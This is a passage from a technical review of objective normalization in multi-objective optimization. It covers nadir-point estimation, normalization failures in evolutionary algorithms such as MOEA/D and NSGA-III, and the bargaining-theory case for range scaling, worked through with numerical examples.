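With a finite μ, boundary decomposition may leave out some Pareto-optimal solutions. If one of these is the only critical point for an objective, the method finds the worst value among the remaining solutions, which is lower than the true nadir value.

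In the four-solution example with K = 10, the method finds (10, 0.5, 0.5) whenever μ is above 9. With μ = 8, α is large enough that this solution's value of 10 on the first objective outweighs its advantage on the other two. The solution then scores worse than (0, 1, 1) for all weights, and the estimated first nadir value drops from 10 to 1.

Zheng and Wang state that their condition on M is necessary and sufficient, but they prove only that it is sufficient. In this example M is 20, yet the method finds the solution with μ = 15. The method therefore keeps every solution whose trade-off is within the limit, but it may also keep some whose trade-off exceeds it.

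A further difficulty is that μ applies to normalized objectives, and normalizing them requires a nadir estimate. Suppose μ is 8. If the initial estimate of the first nadir value is 1, the method drops (10, 0.5, 0.5) and the estimate stays at 1. If the initial estimate is 10, the same solution becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5) after normalization, M falls to 2, and the method finds it. Both estimates are therefore consistent with μ = 8. With μ = 100, this ambiguity can arise in the example only if K is above 101.

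On continuous fronts, the effect depends on how steep the front is near its ends. On the curve √f1 + √f2 = 1, the loss on one objective per unit gained on the other grows without bound as the other nears its best value, so no finite μ is large enough to recover the true nadir point. Solving the inner problem gives a nadir estimate of ((μ + 1) / (μ + 2))² for both objectives. This is 0.98 for μ = 100, 0.84 for μ = 10 and 0.44 for μ = 1, while the true value is 1. Zheng and Wang observed the same pattern on a benchmark whose front also bulges toward the ideal point, where lowering μ from 100 to 1 moved the estimate away from the true nadir point and toward the ideal point.

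On this symmetric curve, both ranges shrink equally, so the balanced solution stays the same. On the curve f2 = (1 − f1)², only the end where f1 is worst has such extreme trade-offs. With μ = 1, the nadir estimate for f1 falls to 0.75 while the estimate for f2 stays at 1, which moves the balanced solution from (0.38, 0.38) to (0.33, 0.44). With μ = 100, the estimate for f1 is 0.995 and the balanced solution barely changes.

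Zheng and Wang argue that a solution with an extremely large trade-off is in practice no different from an inferior one. This is a reasonable argument for leaving it out of the normalization, since one such solution could stretch an objective's range and reduce that objective's influence on the choice. But a strict limit makes the scale depend on the user's preferences, so two people with the same problem and weights can get different solutions because they chose different values of μ.

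## What happens when both points are estimated during the search?

Exact methods and heuristics such as boundary decomposition find the nadir point in a separate computation. Most evolutionary algorithms instead estimate both points while they run, usually from the current population. Revising the estimates in every generation creates a feedback loop in which the population sets the estimated ranges, the ranges affect how the algorithm ranks solutions, and the surviving solutions set the next ranges. As He and colleagues explain, an inaccurate nadir point puts the objectives on the wrong scales, which can misdirect the search and make the next estimate worse.

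The strength of this loop depends on how the algorithm compares solutions. Rescaling an objective changes the scalarized scores that MOEA/D compares, but not Pareto dominance. NSGA-III, an algorithm for problems with many objectives, ranks solutions by dominance first and uses scaled distances only to choose among solutions of the same rank. On DTLZ3, a three-objective benchmark with many local optima, normalization left MOEA/D's solutions poorly distributed, while NSGA-III found well-distributed solutions with or without it.

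### The minimum-maximum rule

The simplest rule uses the lowest and highest values of each objective in the population as the ideal and nadir estimates. Many algorithms take these values only from nondominated solutions, those that no other member of the population dominates. This excludes many poor solutions, but early in the search there may be few nondominated solutions, and their values may lie close together on some objectives.

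Ishibuchi, Doi and Nojima tested this rule in 2017, in experiments that He and colleagues draw on throughout their survey. They ran MOEA/D with and without normalization on problems with 3, 5, 8 and 10 objectives, 51 times each. They measured the hypervolume of the final solutions on the true normalized scale, so estimation errors could not distort the measurement. The table shows how normalization affected MOEA/D with a constant of one millionth in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

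| Problems | Ranges on the Pareto front | Effect of normalization |
|---|---|---|
| WFG4–9, 3 and 5 objectives | Different | Helped |
| WFG4–9, 8 and 10 objectives | Different | Hurt in almost all cases |
| DTLZ1–4 | Equal | Hurt, often severely |
| DTLZ1–4 with rescaled objectives | Very different | Needed for good results |
| Sign-reversed WFG4–9 | Different | Helped |
| Sign-reversed DTLZ1–4 | Equal | Helped on most, for unknown reasons |

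The ten-objective WFG problems need normalization because the last objective's range is ten times the first's. Normalization failed there because the estimates were poor. In a ten-objective run on DTLZ1, the estimated ranges in the first ten generations varied from about 0.2 for some objectives to more than 5 for others, although every true range is 0.5. In a similar run on WFG9, some estimated ranges were close to zero while others were around 3. In both runs, the population lost much of its diversity within those ten generations.

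As on the straight front earlier, an objective with a tiny estimated range can largely determine which solution is chosen. In an example from the same experiments, an objective's nondominated values run from 0.10 to 0.11, a range of 0.01, so normalization turns another solution's value of 1.00 into 89.99.

The three researchers also built a deceptive version of DTLZ1–4, where the objectives have equal ranges on the front but very different ones away from it. An early estimate can then be correct for the population but badly wrong for the front. MOEA/D did well on these problems without normalization. NSGA-III and the related algorithm θ-DEA, whose normalization is more elaborate, did very badly on two of the four problems when there were eight or ten objectives. So using dominance as the first criterion does not always protect an algorithm from a bad scale.

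### Would Chebyshev scalarization fail in the same way?

MOEA/D used penalty-based boundary intersection (PBI) in these runs, not the Chebyshev function. PBI draws a ray from the ideal point in the direction of the weight vector. It minimizes a solution's distance along the ray plus a multiple, here five, of its distance from the ray. The best solution normally lies where the ray meets the front.

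A wrong scale can make this fail. Take the straight front f1 + f2 = 1 again, with a correct ideal point and estimated ranges r1 and r2. The ray along the f1 axis should lead to (1, 0), where f1 is at its worst. After normalization, this solution scores 1/r1, while the opposite end, (0, 1), scores 5/r2. If r1 is less than a fifth of r2, (0, 1) has the lower score, so the algorithm keeps it and discards (1, 0), the solution that would have shown that r1 was too small.

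Nearby rays jump to the opposite end too. If k = r1/r2 is below 1/5, the largest f1 value that any ray selects is:

k(5 + k) / (1 + k²)

For widths of 0.2 and 5, k is 0.04 and the limit is 0.20, so the population loses four fifths of the front.

The next generation depends on how the algorithm estimates the ideal point. If it recomputes both points from the survivors, f1 runs from 0 to 0.20 and f2 from 0.80 to 1. The two ranges are equal again, which hides the problem, but the search stays on that fifth of the front. If the algorithm keeps the best value found so far and has already found a solution with f2 = 0, the range of f2 is 1, and the rays reach the whole front again in the next generation. This calculation assumes the algorithm solves every subproblem exactly, which a real search does not, but it shows why remembering old ideal values can matter.

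The Chebyshev function behaves differently on this front. With 11 evenly spaced weight vectors and the same error, the solutions are spread very unevenly, with one at an f1 value of 1.00, the next at 0.26, and the other nine at 0.14 or less. But the weight vector that gives f1 zero weight still yields (1, 0) at any scale, so the next population contains both ends of the front, which corrects the estimates.

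That protection weakens with more objectives. On a front where ten objectives sum to 1, finding the worst value of one objective in this way requires a weight vector that is zero for that objective and positive for the other nine. An evenly spaced set that includes such vectors has at least 48,620 members, but the ten-objective runs used 275.

The erratic early widths and the 89.99 example come from the normalization, so they also matter for Chebyshev scalarization. The abrupt loss of one end of the front comes from PBI. The experiments do not show how often MOEA/D with the Chebyshev function would lose diversity, or whether normalization would hurt it on the same problems. *Effect of Objective Normalization and Penalty Parameter on Penalty Boundary Intersection...* (Chen et al., 2021) analyzes the effect of unstable normalization mathematically and tests the results on problems with three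 to 15 objectives, but its analysis also concerns PBI.

### Adding a constant

A larger constant in the denominator limits how much very small widths inflate the normalized values. With a constant of 1, the value of 89.99 falls to 0.89. In the 2017 experiments, raising the constant from one millionth to 1 fixed most of the severe failures, but not those on DTLZ3 and DTLZ4.

The constant also undoes part of the normalization. Suppose the front is a line from (0, 3) to (1, 0), so the true ranges are 1 and 3. Adding 1 to each range makes them 2 and 4, and the normalized front runs from (0, 0.75) to (0.5, 0). With equal weights, Chebyshev scalarization should choose (0.50, 1.50), halfway along both ranges. With the constant it chooses (0.60, 1.20), and without normalization it would choose (0.75, 0.75).

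The best constant varies between problems, so Pang and colleagues let their tuner pick one between one millionth and 25 for each test problem. According to He and colleagues, a suitable constant could restore the lost diversity. But tuning took thousands of runs on each problem, so it is impractical for someone who wants to solve a problem only once.

Taking the minimum and maximum over the whole population, rather than only the nondominated solutions, also makes very small widths less likely. Combined with a constant of 1, this gave the best results on many of the DTLZ and WFG problems. On the sign-reversed problems, however, using the whole population made normalization with a small constant clearly worse. Dominated solutions can widen a range that is too narrow, but also one that is already correct.

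### Waiting for the population to settle

Early estimates are the least reliable, so some algorithms delay normalization. He and colleagues describe a method by Saxena and Kapoor in which NSGA-III starts with the objectives' original scales and subtracts only the estimated ideal values. It switches to full normalization once a test indicates that the population has stabilized, and updates the nadir point only when that test is met. Another algorithm, MOMBI-II, keeps the nadir estimates from the last five generations and uses their variance to determine how to update the current one.

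A second approach phases normalization in gradually. In a method that He developed with other coauthors, a parameter α rises from 0 to 1 during the run. If a is the estimated ideal value and r the estimated range, the method replaces an objective value f with the following, apart from a tiny constant:

(f − a) × ((1 − α) + α/r)

This is a weighted average of the raw and the normalized shortfall. Halfway through, widths of 0.2 and 5 act like widths of 0.33 and 1.67, so they differ by a factor of 5 instead of 25. In the experiments the survey cites, this average was more robust than full normalization throughout.

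The formula works less well when the ranges are large numbers. The footbridge ranges are $30,000 for cost and 500 kg for weight. At α = 0.99, the multipliers are 0.0100 for cost and 0.0120 for weight, so the objectives are still almost on their raw scales. Full normalization would give weight a multiplier 60 times that of cost. Almost all of the change therefore comes in the last 1% of the schedule, when the search has little time left to respond. Choosing units that put the ranges near 1 would avoid this, but it requires a rough idea of the ranges.

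Frequent updates can also do harm. The algorithm RVEA normally rescales its reference vectors, which play the same role as weight vectors, every ten generations. When it rescaled them every generation instead, its results on DTLZ3 became significantly worse. Another method evolves two populations together, one with normalization and one without, and estimates the ideal and nadir points from both. This improved MOEA/D on various problems, probably because a bad scale can misdirect only one population.

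All this favors slow updates, but not any particular schedule. He et al. (2021) noted that nobody had yet benchmarked the many normalization methods against each other.

### NSGA-III's hyperplane

NSGA-III estimates the nadir point by extending a plane through a few extreme solutions, so it does not need to find the worst values directly. It first subtracts the best value found so far from each objective. Then, for each objective i, it looks for a solution close to that objective's axis, where all other objectives are near their ideal values. It does this with a Chebyshev function that multiplies every objective except i by one million. Finally, it passes a plane through these extreme points (a hyperplane if there are more than three objectives) and estimates each objective's range as the distance from the origin to where the plane crosses that objective's axis.

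Estimating the nadir point from where the plane through the extreme points crosses the axes can recover a range that the points themselves do not cover. On the triangular front f1 + f2 + f3 = 1, a payoff table built from the midpoints of the edges halves every nadir value. The plane through the same three points contains the front and crosses each axis at the correct value of 1.

On an inverted triangular front, the method overestimates the nadir point. For example, if the front is f1 + f2 + f3 = 2 with no objective above 1, the true nadir point is (1, 1, 1). The solutions nearest the axes are (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). The plane through them crosses every axis at 2, so the estimated nadir point is (2, 2, 2). This error doesn't change the Chebyshev choice because it doubles every range. On an asymmetric front, the ranges may be wrong by different factors.

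The plane can also be very unstable when the extreme points lie close together. With two objectives, the line through (0.50, 0.52) and (0.52, 0.49) gives ranges of 0.85 and 1.27. If the last coordinate were 0.51 instead of 0.49, the ranges would be 1.54 and 0.77. A change of 0.02 in one coordinate thus reverses which objective has the wider range.

Sometimes the plane is unusable. If two extreme points coincide, the points don't determine a single plane. Even when they do, the plane can cross an axis at a negative value, which cannot be a range. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (Opris, Dang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the extreme points (2, 1, 2), (1, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 0) define a plane that crosses the first axis at −8.

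The original description of NSGA-III did not mention these cases, so programmers had to devise their own solutions. He and colleagues cite a comparison in which a small difference between two implementations of the normalization made a vast difference to the results. The procedure that Opris and colleagues analyze has two levels of fallback:

- If the extreme points do not define a unique plane, or any intercept is below a set threshold or above the highest nondominated value found so far, it rejects the whole plane. It then uses the highest value of each objective among the current nondominated solutions.
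- If the range of an objective is still below the threshold, it uses the highest value of that objective in the whole population, including dominated solutions.

These rules largely follow *Investigating the Normalization Procedure of NSGA-III* (Blank, Deb and Roy, 2019), which also carries the previous generation's extreme points forward as candidates for the next set, so that the estimate does not jump when the population loses one. In its experiments, the plane was much more accurate than the extreme points alone on DTLZ problems and their rescaled versions. Tanabe points out that the fronts of these problems have regular shapes, and that a later study found the plane inaccurate on DTLZ7, whose front consists of separate pieces. The evidence for the plane is therefore good for roughly triangular fronts but weak for others.

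In their runtime analysis, Opris and colleagues prove that NSGA-III finds the whole Pareto front of several artificial problems in a reasonable expected time. One problem uses strings of n zeros and ones. In the four-objective version, the goals are to maximize the number of ones and the number of zeros in each half of the string. (Because the objectives are maximized, the normalization works in the opposite direction from usual.) NSGA-III needs on the order of n log n generations to find the front of this problem.

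The proof of this result relies on having so many reference points, which are NSGA-III's version of weight vectors, that two nondominated solutions with different objective values never share one. If the population is also large enough, the algorithm cannot lose a nondominated set of objective values unless it finds a solution that dominates them. The result does not show that the plane gives accurate ranges, because the proof requires a threshold at least as high as the largest possible objective value. The algorithm therefore accepts an intercept only if it equals that largest value exactly, and otherwise uses observed values.

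In principle, enough reference points can protect a search from a poor scale, but the number required is impractical. For strings of length 100 and four objectives, the theorem requires a population of at least 2,601 and about 86 million reference points. The algorithm may well work with far fewer, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Dominance-resistant solutions

A dominance-resistant solution has nearly the best values on some objectives and very poor values on others. It can be far from the Pareto front, yet few solutions dominate it, because a solution that dominates it must at least match it on the objectives where it is nearly ideal.

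This quickly becomes harder with more objectives. Suppose the front is f1 + f2 + f3 = 1 and the population contains the solution (10, 0.05, 0.05). To dominate it, a solution on the front needs values of at most 0.05 on both the second and third objectives. If solutions are spread evenly over the front, only about 1 in 200 do. With five objectives and 0.05 on four of them, this falls to about 1 in 6,700, and with ten objectives and 0.05 on nine of them, to about 1 in 1.4 million.

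As long as this solution remains nondominated in the population, the minimum-maximum rule estimates the first nadir value as 10 instead of 1. With three objectives and equal weights, Chebyshev scalarization then gives a solution with f1 = 0.83 instead of 0.33.

Looking only at extreme points can make the problem worse. Suppose the search finds the solutions (1, 0.02, 0.02) and (10, 0.01, 0.01). The second is ten times worse on the first objective but slightly closer to the first axis. NSGA-III's function gives them scores of 20,000 and 10,000, so the second, with the lower score, becomes the extreme point. One remedy in the survey by He and colleagues is to add the straight-line distance from the axis to 1% of the objective's value. The scores are then 0.038 and 0.114, so the first solution becomes the extreme point instead.

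Another remedy removes outliers from the population before estimating the nadir point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues discard a nondominated solution if one of its values is more than six standard deviations above the mean. But outliers also raise the mean and the standard deviation, so if k of N solutions share an extreme value, they can lie at most √((N − k)/k) standard deviations above the mean. With 91 solutions, two such outliers can reach 6.7 standard deviations, but three can reach only 5.4, so the rule never removes three equally extreme solutions, however bad they are. Outliers would affect a rule based on the median less.

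Asafuddoula and colleagues compare the nadir estimates of successive generations and take the lower value for each objective. A new outlier therefore cannot raise the estimate, but one that was already present in the previous generation can. They conclude that detecting and removing dominance-resistant solutions is difficult and needs more research.

### When the search covers only part of the front

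Some algorithms search only the region near a decision maker's reference point. When they work as intended, their population converges on that region and contains less and less information about the ends of the front, which makes the feedback loop hard to avoid.

Tanabe tested three such algorithms on problems with two to six objectives, running each 31 times. With R-NSGA-II, which favors nondominated solutions close to the reference point, the estimate of the ideal point from the current population was good at first but got worse as the search converged. The standard algorithm NSGA-II, which is designed to cover the whole front, estimated both points much better in most cases.

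Mogami and Tanabe examined R-NSGA-II more closely on two-objective problems, comparing it with a version that doesn't normalize. They again used 31 runs each, with 50,000 evaluations per run. The table shows how far, on average, the final solutions fell short of the preferred region, so lower is better. The SDTLZ problems are DTLZ problems with the second objective multiplied by 10, and here their preferred regions are defined on the normalized objectives.

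| Problem | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 0.0052 | 0.0189 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.0085 | 0.0919 |
| DTLZ3 | 0.0127 | 0.0905 |
| DTLZ4 | 0.0598 | 0.0454 |
| SDTLZ1 | 0.2635 | 0.0189 |
| SDTLZ2 | 0.1856 | 0.0964 |
| SDTLZ3 | 0.1831 | 0.1005 |

Normalization made the results worse on three of the four problems with equal ranges. Mogami and Tanabe plotted the population on DTLZ2 during the search. After 1,000 evaluations it was still widely spread, and the estimated center of the preferred region was close to the true one. By 3,000 evaluations the population had reached the front, but the estimated center had moved far from the true one, and by 5,000 the error was even larger.

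The curvature of the front helps explain this. In a small segment of the front, the ratio of the two ranges is roughly the slope of that segment. A straight front has the same slope everywhere, so even a narrow population gives the correct ratio. DTLZ1 has a straight front and was affected least of the three. The front of DTLZ2 is a quarter circle, so the ratio a narrow population gives depends on where the population lies on the front.

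Tanabe illustrates a preferred region on DTLZ2 with the reference point (0.6, 0.4), for which the closest solution on the front is (0.83, 0.55). Suppose the population has gathered around that solution, with f1 between 0.78 and 0.88. Then f2 runs from about 0.63 down to 0.47, so its estimated range is 1.5 times that of f1, although the true ranges are equal. With the objectives rescaled by these estimates, the closest solution becomes (0.73, 0.68), and the search starts moving away from (0.83, 0.55). If the population stays narrow and the algorithm keeps updating the scale, the search eventually settles near (0.78, 0.63).

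On the SDTLZ problems, the version with normalization did better, but mainly because the version without it was aiming at a different region. The normalized version's distances are almost the same as on the corresponding DTLZ problems, so normalization removed the effect of the unequal units but left the drift. Omitting normalization is therefore a good remedy only when the objectives already have similar ranges. Tanabe also found that R-NSGA-II without normalization was usually best on problems with similar ranges and always worst on the SDTLZ problems.

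An archive can preserve information that the population loses. Tanabe's archive needs only one solution per objective. Whenever the algorithm generates new solutions, it combines them with the archive, removes dominated solutions and keeps the one with the highest value for each objective. The ideal estimate separately uses the best values found so far, so it stays accurate as the population shrinks.

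The nadir estimate is less reliable because the archive may keep poor extreme solutions from early in the run. The search no longer explores the ends of the front, so it rarely finds solutions that dominate these extremes, and they have much the same effect as dominance-resistant solutions. This explains the archive's poor nadir estimates in Tanabe's comparison. On the two-objective SDTLZ problems, however, R-NSGA-II did best with the archive late in the search. Early on, it did better with the best ideal values found so far and nadir values from the current population.

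Mogami and Tanabe conclude that these algorithms cannot approximate a preferred region on normalized objectives without the true ideal and nadir points. That conclusion seems too strong, since the drift comes from updating the scale with a population that no longer represents the front. Someone could estimate both points before the search and keep them fixed. The estimates would still contain errors, but the search could not make them worse. Mogami and Tanabe suggest adding a search for the corners of the front, but they have not yet tested it.

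## What does scaling by the Pareto range assume about the objectives?

Suppose we know both points exactly. With equal weights, Chebyshev scalarization treats two losses as equally bad if they are the same fraction of their objectives' Pareto ranges. The footbridge ranges are $30,000 and 500 kg, so being $6,000 above the cheapest design counts the same as being 100 kg above the lightest, because each is 20% of its range. An engineer who uses equal weights therefore equates 1 kg with $60.

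That figure comes from designs A and C, which happen to lie at the two ends of the front. If C cost $80,000 instead of $50,000, the cost range would double and each kilogram would count as much as $120, even though the crane and the budget were the same. A perfect estimate of the nadir point gives the new range correctly, but what a kilogram is worth to the engineer is a value judgment that somebody still has to make.

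### An argument from bargaining theory

The best-known argument for this kind of scaling comes from bargaining theory, where the objectives belong to different people. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, consider two people who have to agree on an outcome. If they fail, they both get a fallback outcome called the disagreement point. Four axioms single out one agreement:

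- Pareto optimality: the agreement is Pareto-optimal, with the two people's utilities as the objectives.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Affine invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Individual monotonicity: suppose one person can now get at least as much as before at every level of the other's utility, and the other's best possible outcome is the same. Then the first person doesn't end up worse off.

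Under the only agreement that satisfies all four, each person moves the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to their own best possible outcome.

Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, apply this idea to problems where each evaluation is expensive. If d_i is the disagreement value of objective i and a_i its ideal value, they define the benefit ratio of a solution x as:

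(d_i − f_i(x)) / (d_i − a_i)

They then choose the Pareto-optimal solution whose smallest benefit ratio is highest. This rule also works on fronts with gaps. They write that the standard disagreement point is the nadir point. With that choice, each objective's benefit ratio is one minus its normalized shortfall, so the rule is Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights, restricted to Pareto-optimal solutions.

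The axioms are reasonable for two people with equal standing whose satisfaction can't be measured in a common unit, but they are harder to defend for cost and weight. Affine invariance discards any knowledge of how a unit of one objective compares with a unit of another, which the engineer may have, for instance from the price of hiring a bigger crane. Symmetry makes the weights equal, which fairness can justify for people but not for objectives such as cost. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) drops symmetry, adds a consistency condition, and obtains a family of solutions with different weights. Binois and colleagues explicitly assume that all objectives are equally important, and consider the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution useless otherwise.

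In bargaining, the disagreement point is the outcome if the talks fail, and new options do not change it. Using the nadir point instead weakens the argument further, because the nadir point depends on the options, and this can break individual monotonicity.

For example, suppose the front consists of two straight segments, one from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.25) and the other from there to (1, 0). The nadir point is (1, 1) and the balanced solution is (0.25, 0.25). Now add (0.5, 0), along with all mixtures of it and the old solutions. This improves the options for the second objective, which can now reach its best value with the first at 0.5 instead of 1. With a disagreement point fixed at (1, 1), the solution remains (0.25, 0.25). But the nadir value of the first objective falls to 0.5, which doubles that objective's weight and moves the balanced solution to (0.20, 0.40), so the second objective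 gets worse because its options improved.

### Three or more parties

With more than two parties, equal proportional gains can be wasteful. Suppose three people can choose either of two plans or any mixture of them. One plan gives the first and second person their largest possible gain and the third nothing, while the other gives the second and third person their largest possible gain and the first nothing. An even mixture produces proportional gains of (0.5, 1, 0.5). To equalize them, the group would have to cut the second person's gain to 0.5 without helping anyone else. Driesen cites a 1979 result by Roth that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is inefficient in a large class of problems.

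In Chebyshev terms this is a tie, like the one between designs C and D, because the smallest gain is 0.5 either way. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, breaks such ties by comparing the second-smallest gains, then the third-smallest, and so on. Imai proves that, for any number of people, this rule applied to normalized utilities is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance to changes of utility scale, a version of individual monotonicity, and a condition on unchosen options. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, overlook this result when they write that there is no axiomatic setting for three or more objectives. Imai's result covers the version with tie-breaking, which is the one an optimizer should use.

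Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl find a similar difference between two and three objectives when they maximize the smallest weighted distance from the nadir point. They prove that every solution is Pareto-optimal for convex problems with two objectives. In their counterexample with three objectives, the nadir point is (1, 2, 1), and (0, 1, 0) ties with (0, 0, 0) even though (0, 0, 0) dominates it.

### Options that nobody chooses

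Imai's condition requires that removing unchosen options not change the choice, provided the ideal point stays the same. Scaling by the Pareto range does not guarantee this. Suppose there are four solutions with two costs each: A (0, 10), B (3, 5.5), C (6, 3) and D (10, 0). The ideal point is (0, 0), the nadir point is (10, 10), and equal weights select B. Adding a fifth solution, E (20, −0.1), which is Pareto-optimal because it has the lowest second cost, changes the ideal point to (0, −0.1) and the nadir point to (20, 10). The ranges are then 20 and 10.1.

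| Solution | Shortfalls without E | Largest | Shortfalls with E | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 10) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| B (3, 5.5) | 0.30 and 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.15 and 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C (6, 3) | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 and 0.31 | **0.31** |
| D (10, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.01 | 0.50 |
| E (20, −0.1) | – | – | 1 and 0 | 1 |

For B, the new shortfalls are 3/20 = 0.15 and 5.6/10.1 = 0.55. For C, they are 6/20 = 0.30 and 3.1/10.1 = 0.31. The first objective now counts about half as much as before, so C wins easily, and even D scores better than B. E ties for the worst score. Someone who wanted C to win and could add options would only need to add E.

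With three objectives, an unchosen option can do the same without moving the ideal point. Suppose the solutions are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). With equal weights, the fourth has the lowest score, 0.6, and is chosen. Adding (10, 0.2, 0.2) leaves the ideal point at (0, 0, 0) but widens the first objective's range from 1 to 10, so the fifth is chosen instead, with a score of 0.3. This violates Imai's condition directly.

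In a true bargaining problem, E would have no effect. Under the usual definition, which Driesen also uses, the ideal values come only from outcomes at least as good as the disagreement point for every player. With the disagreement point fixed at (10, 10), E is excluded because its first cost is 20, which is worse than 10.

A limit on acceptable trade-offs, like the one in Zheng and Wang's boundary decomposition, can also exclude E. Moving from D to E lowers the second cost by 0.1 and raises the first by 10, a ratio of 100 to 1, or about 50 to 1 when each change is measured as a fraction of its wider range. A limit of 10 therefore keeps E out of the nadir estimate, but Zheng and Wang's setting of 100 would include it. With E excluded and the ideal value still at −0.1, the ranges are 10 and 10.1, and B is again chosen, with a score of 0.55 against 0.60 for C. Choosing the limit is another value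 judgment, although most people probably find it easier to reject an absurd trade than to say exactly what a fair one is.

It can be reasonable to let unchosen options matter. Driesen discusses Luce and Raiffa's argument that the best outcome people could hope for affects what they demand. Suppose two people share one unit of money and would split it evenly. If a new rule then caps the second person's share at one half, the even split is still possible, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives two thirds to the first person and one third to the second. That is a plausible prediction of how they would negotiate, but it is a poor reason for a single decision maker to change their mind about two costs, because adding E gives them no information about how much either cost matters.

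Very wide ranges also occur in practice. Binois and colleagues tuned six settings of a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Their eight objectives covered accuracy, prediction error, training time and prediction time. Larger networks were more accurate but slower, which put the estimated nadir point far above the objective values of most networks they tried. On that scale most networks looked close to ideal, and the search raised the smallest benefit ratio by only about 1%. The search chose a network that was faster, but apparently slightly less accurate, than the one they found by comparing ranks.

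### How a new objective changes the scale of the others

The ranges also depend on which objectives are on the list. If someone adds an objective, a Pareto-optimal solution can lose that status only to one that matches it on all the old objectives and beats it on the new one, so every combination of old values on the front stays there. Some previously dominated solutions may also become Pareto-optimal because they do well on the new objective. The ideal values of the old objectives therefore stay the same, while their nadir values can rise but not fall.

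In the network from Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, the ideal point is (4, 3) and the nadir point is (7, 7) when only the first two costs are considered. Including the third cost raises these two nadir values to 11 and 8. For example, (7, 3, 7) dominates the tree with costs (11, 3, 6) on the first two costs, but not on all three, because the tree's third cost is lower.

The ranges of the first two costs thus grow from 3 and 4 to 7 and 5. One unit of the first cost now counts as much as 0.71 units of the second, down from 1.33. Giving the third cost a tiny weight doesn't prevent this, because the nadir point doesn't depend on the weights. Adding an exact copy of an existing objective is harmless, because the copy always has the same shortfall as the original and so doesn't change the maximum. A weighted sum, by contrast, would count that objective twice.

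With many objectives, nearly every solution may be Pareto-optimal. Binois and colleagues calibrated a simulation of people living in a building by adjusting 13 parameters to match nine outputs to target values. Of the 400 parameter combinations they computed, only 55 were dominated, and the nadir point almost coincided with the worst values they observed. In such cases the Pareto range is hardly better than the feasible range, because it largely depends on how far the analyst allowed each parameter to vary.

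### Equal steps within a range

Dividing by the range also assumes that equal steps matter equally along the whole range. Suppose a computation can take between 1 and 100 seconds. Going from 1 to 10 seconds covers 9% of the range on a linear scale but 50% on a logarithmic one. Both scales rank the solutions the same way, so the same solutions are Pareto-optimal, but the balanced choice can differ. When Binois and colleagues took the logarithm of one objective in a two-objective test problem, the choice moved in that objective's favor.

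They therefore propose using ranks instead of values. From 5,000 random solutions to the test problem, this method selected one that ranked roughly 1,200th on both objectives. Taking logarithms or changing units doesn't affect the ranks. But ranks depend on how many solutions lie in each part of the range, so they can change with how the analyst samples solutions. Very different sampling methods led to fairly similar choices in their tests, but they tested only one problem, with two variables.

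### Setting the scale on purpose

A decision maker who sees the ranges can avoid most of these problems by changing the weights. Suppose the engineer considers an extra 500 kg only as bad as an extra $5,000. Since the cost range is $30,000, the second objective should get one sixth of the weight of the first. A then scores 0.17, B 0.60 and C 1, so the engineer should buy A.

This is a good defense of range scaling when somebody actually does it. The engineer has to know the ranges before setting the weights and reconsider the weights whenever the ranges change. If C's price rose to $80,000 and the weights stayed the same, they would equate 500 kg with $10,000 instead of $5,000. But the engineer really thinks that a kilogram matters as much as $10. Someone who thinks this can weight the raw shortfalls directly and needs the nadir point only to see how much is at stake.

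Users may find it easier to state limits than exchange rates. Binois and colleagues let users name the worst value they would accept for an objective, and this limit replaces the objective's nadir value. A tighter limit gives the objective more influence. In the building simulation, they limited the error to 50% on four outputs and 30% on a fifth. The smallest benefit ratio was then less uncertain than with the nadir point alone, and they infer from this that finding the nadir point may have been the hardest part of the problem. In the example with solutions A to E, a limit of 10 on the first cost would make B the choice again. No solution can meet a limit below the ideal value, and Binois and colleagues warn that the method may return a dominated solution if given one.

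Their 2021 chapter also describes using a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, rather than a point taken from the ends of the front. Each objective has an imaginary player who controls some of the variables and adjusts them to improve that objective alone. At the equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own variables. This avoids the search for the nadir point, but someone has to decide which player controls which variables. The chapter recommends the Nash equilibrium when the division of variables matters and the relative scale of the objectives does not, and the nadir point when the objectives' ranges are meaningful to the decision maker.

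Normalization can also express a preference without any change to the weights. He, Nan and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-Based Nonlinear Normalization for Multiobjective Optimization*, give the example of a buyer who wants to see ten cars priced between $40,000 and $400,000. Evenly spaced prices would put half of the cars at $240,000 or more, though few cars on the market cost that much. They argue that most buyers would find a list like 40, 70, 90, 100, 120, 140, 170, 210, 270 and 400 thousand dollars more useful.

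To get such a list, their method replaces each price with the share of cars in the data that cost that much or less. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm then spreads its solutions evenly on the new scale, which puts more of them at prices where the data has more cars. If those ten prices were the data, a $140,000 car would score 0.6 before smoothing, compared with 0.28 after division by the range. Users without data can specify the distribution they want. If they choose a uniform one, the method reduces to ordinary normalization, so dividing by the range expresses a preference too, for evenly spread solutions.

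He, Nan and their coauthors added the method to three evolutionary algorithms and tested three preferences on three problems, all with two objectives. It significantly improved hypervolume in 25 of the 27 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other two. But they measured hypervolume on the transformed scale, which already contains the preference. The results are therefore good evidence that the algorithms deliver the spread the user asked for, but little evidence on whether buyers would choose better cars.

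## How have methods that optimize learned rewards set their scales?

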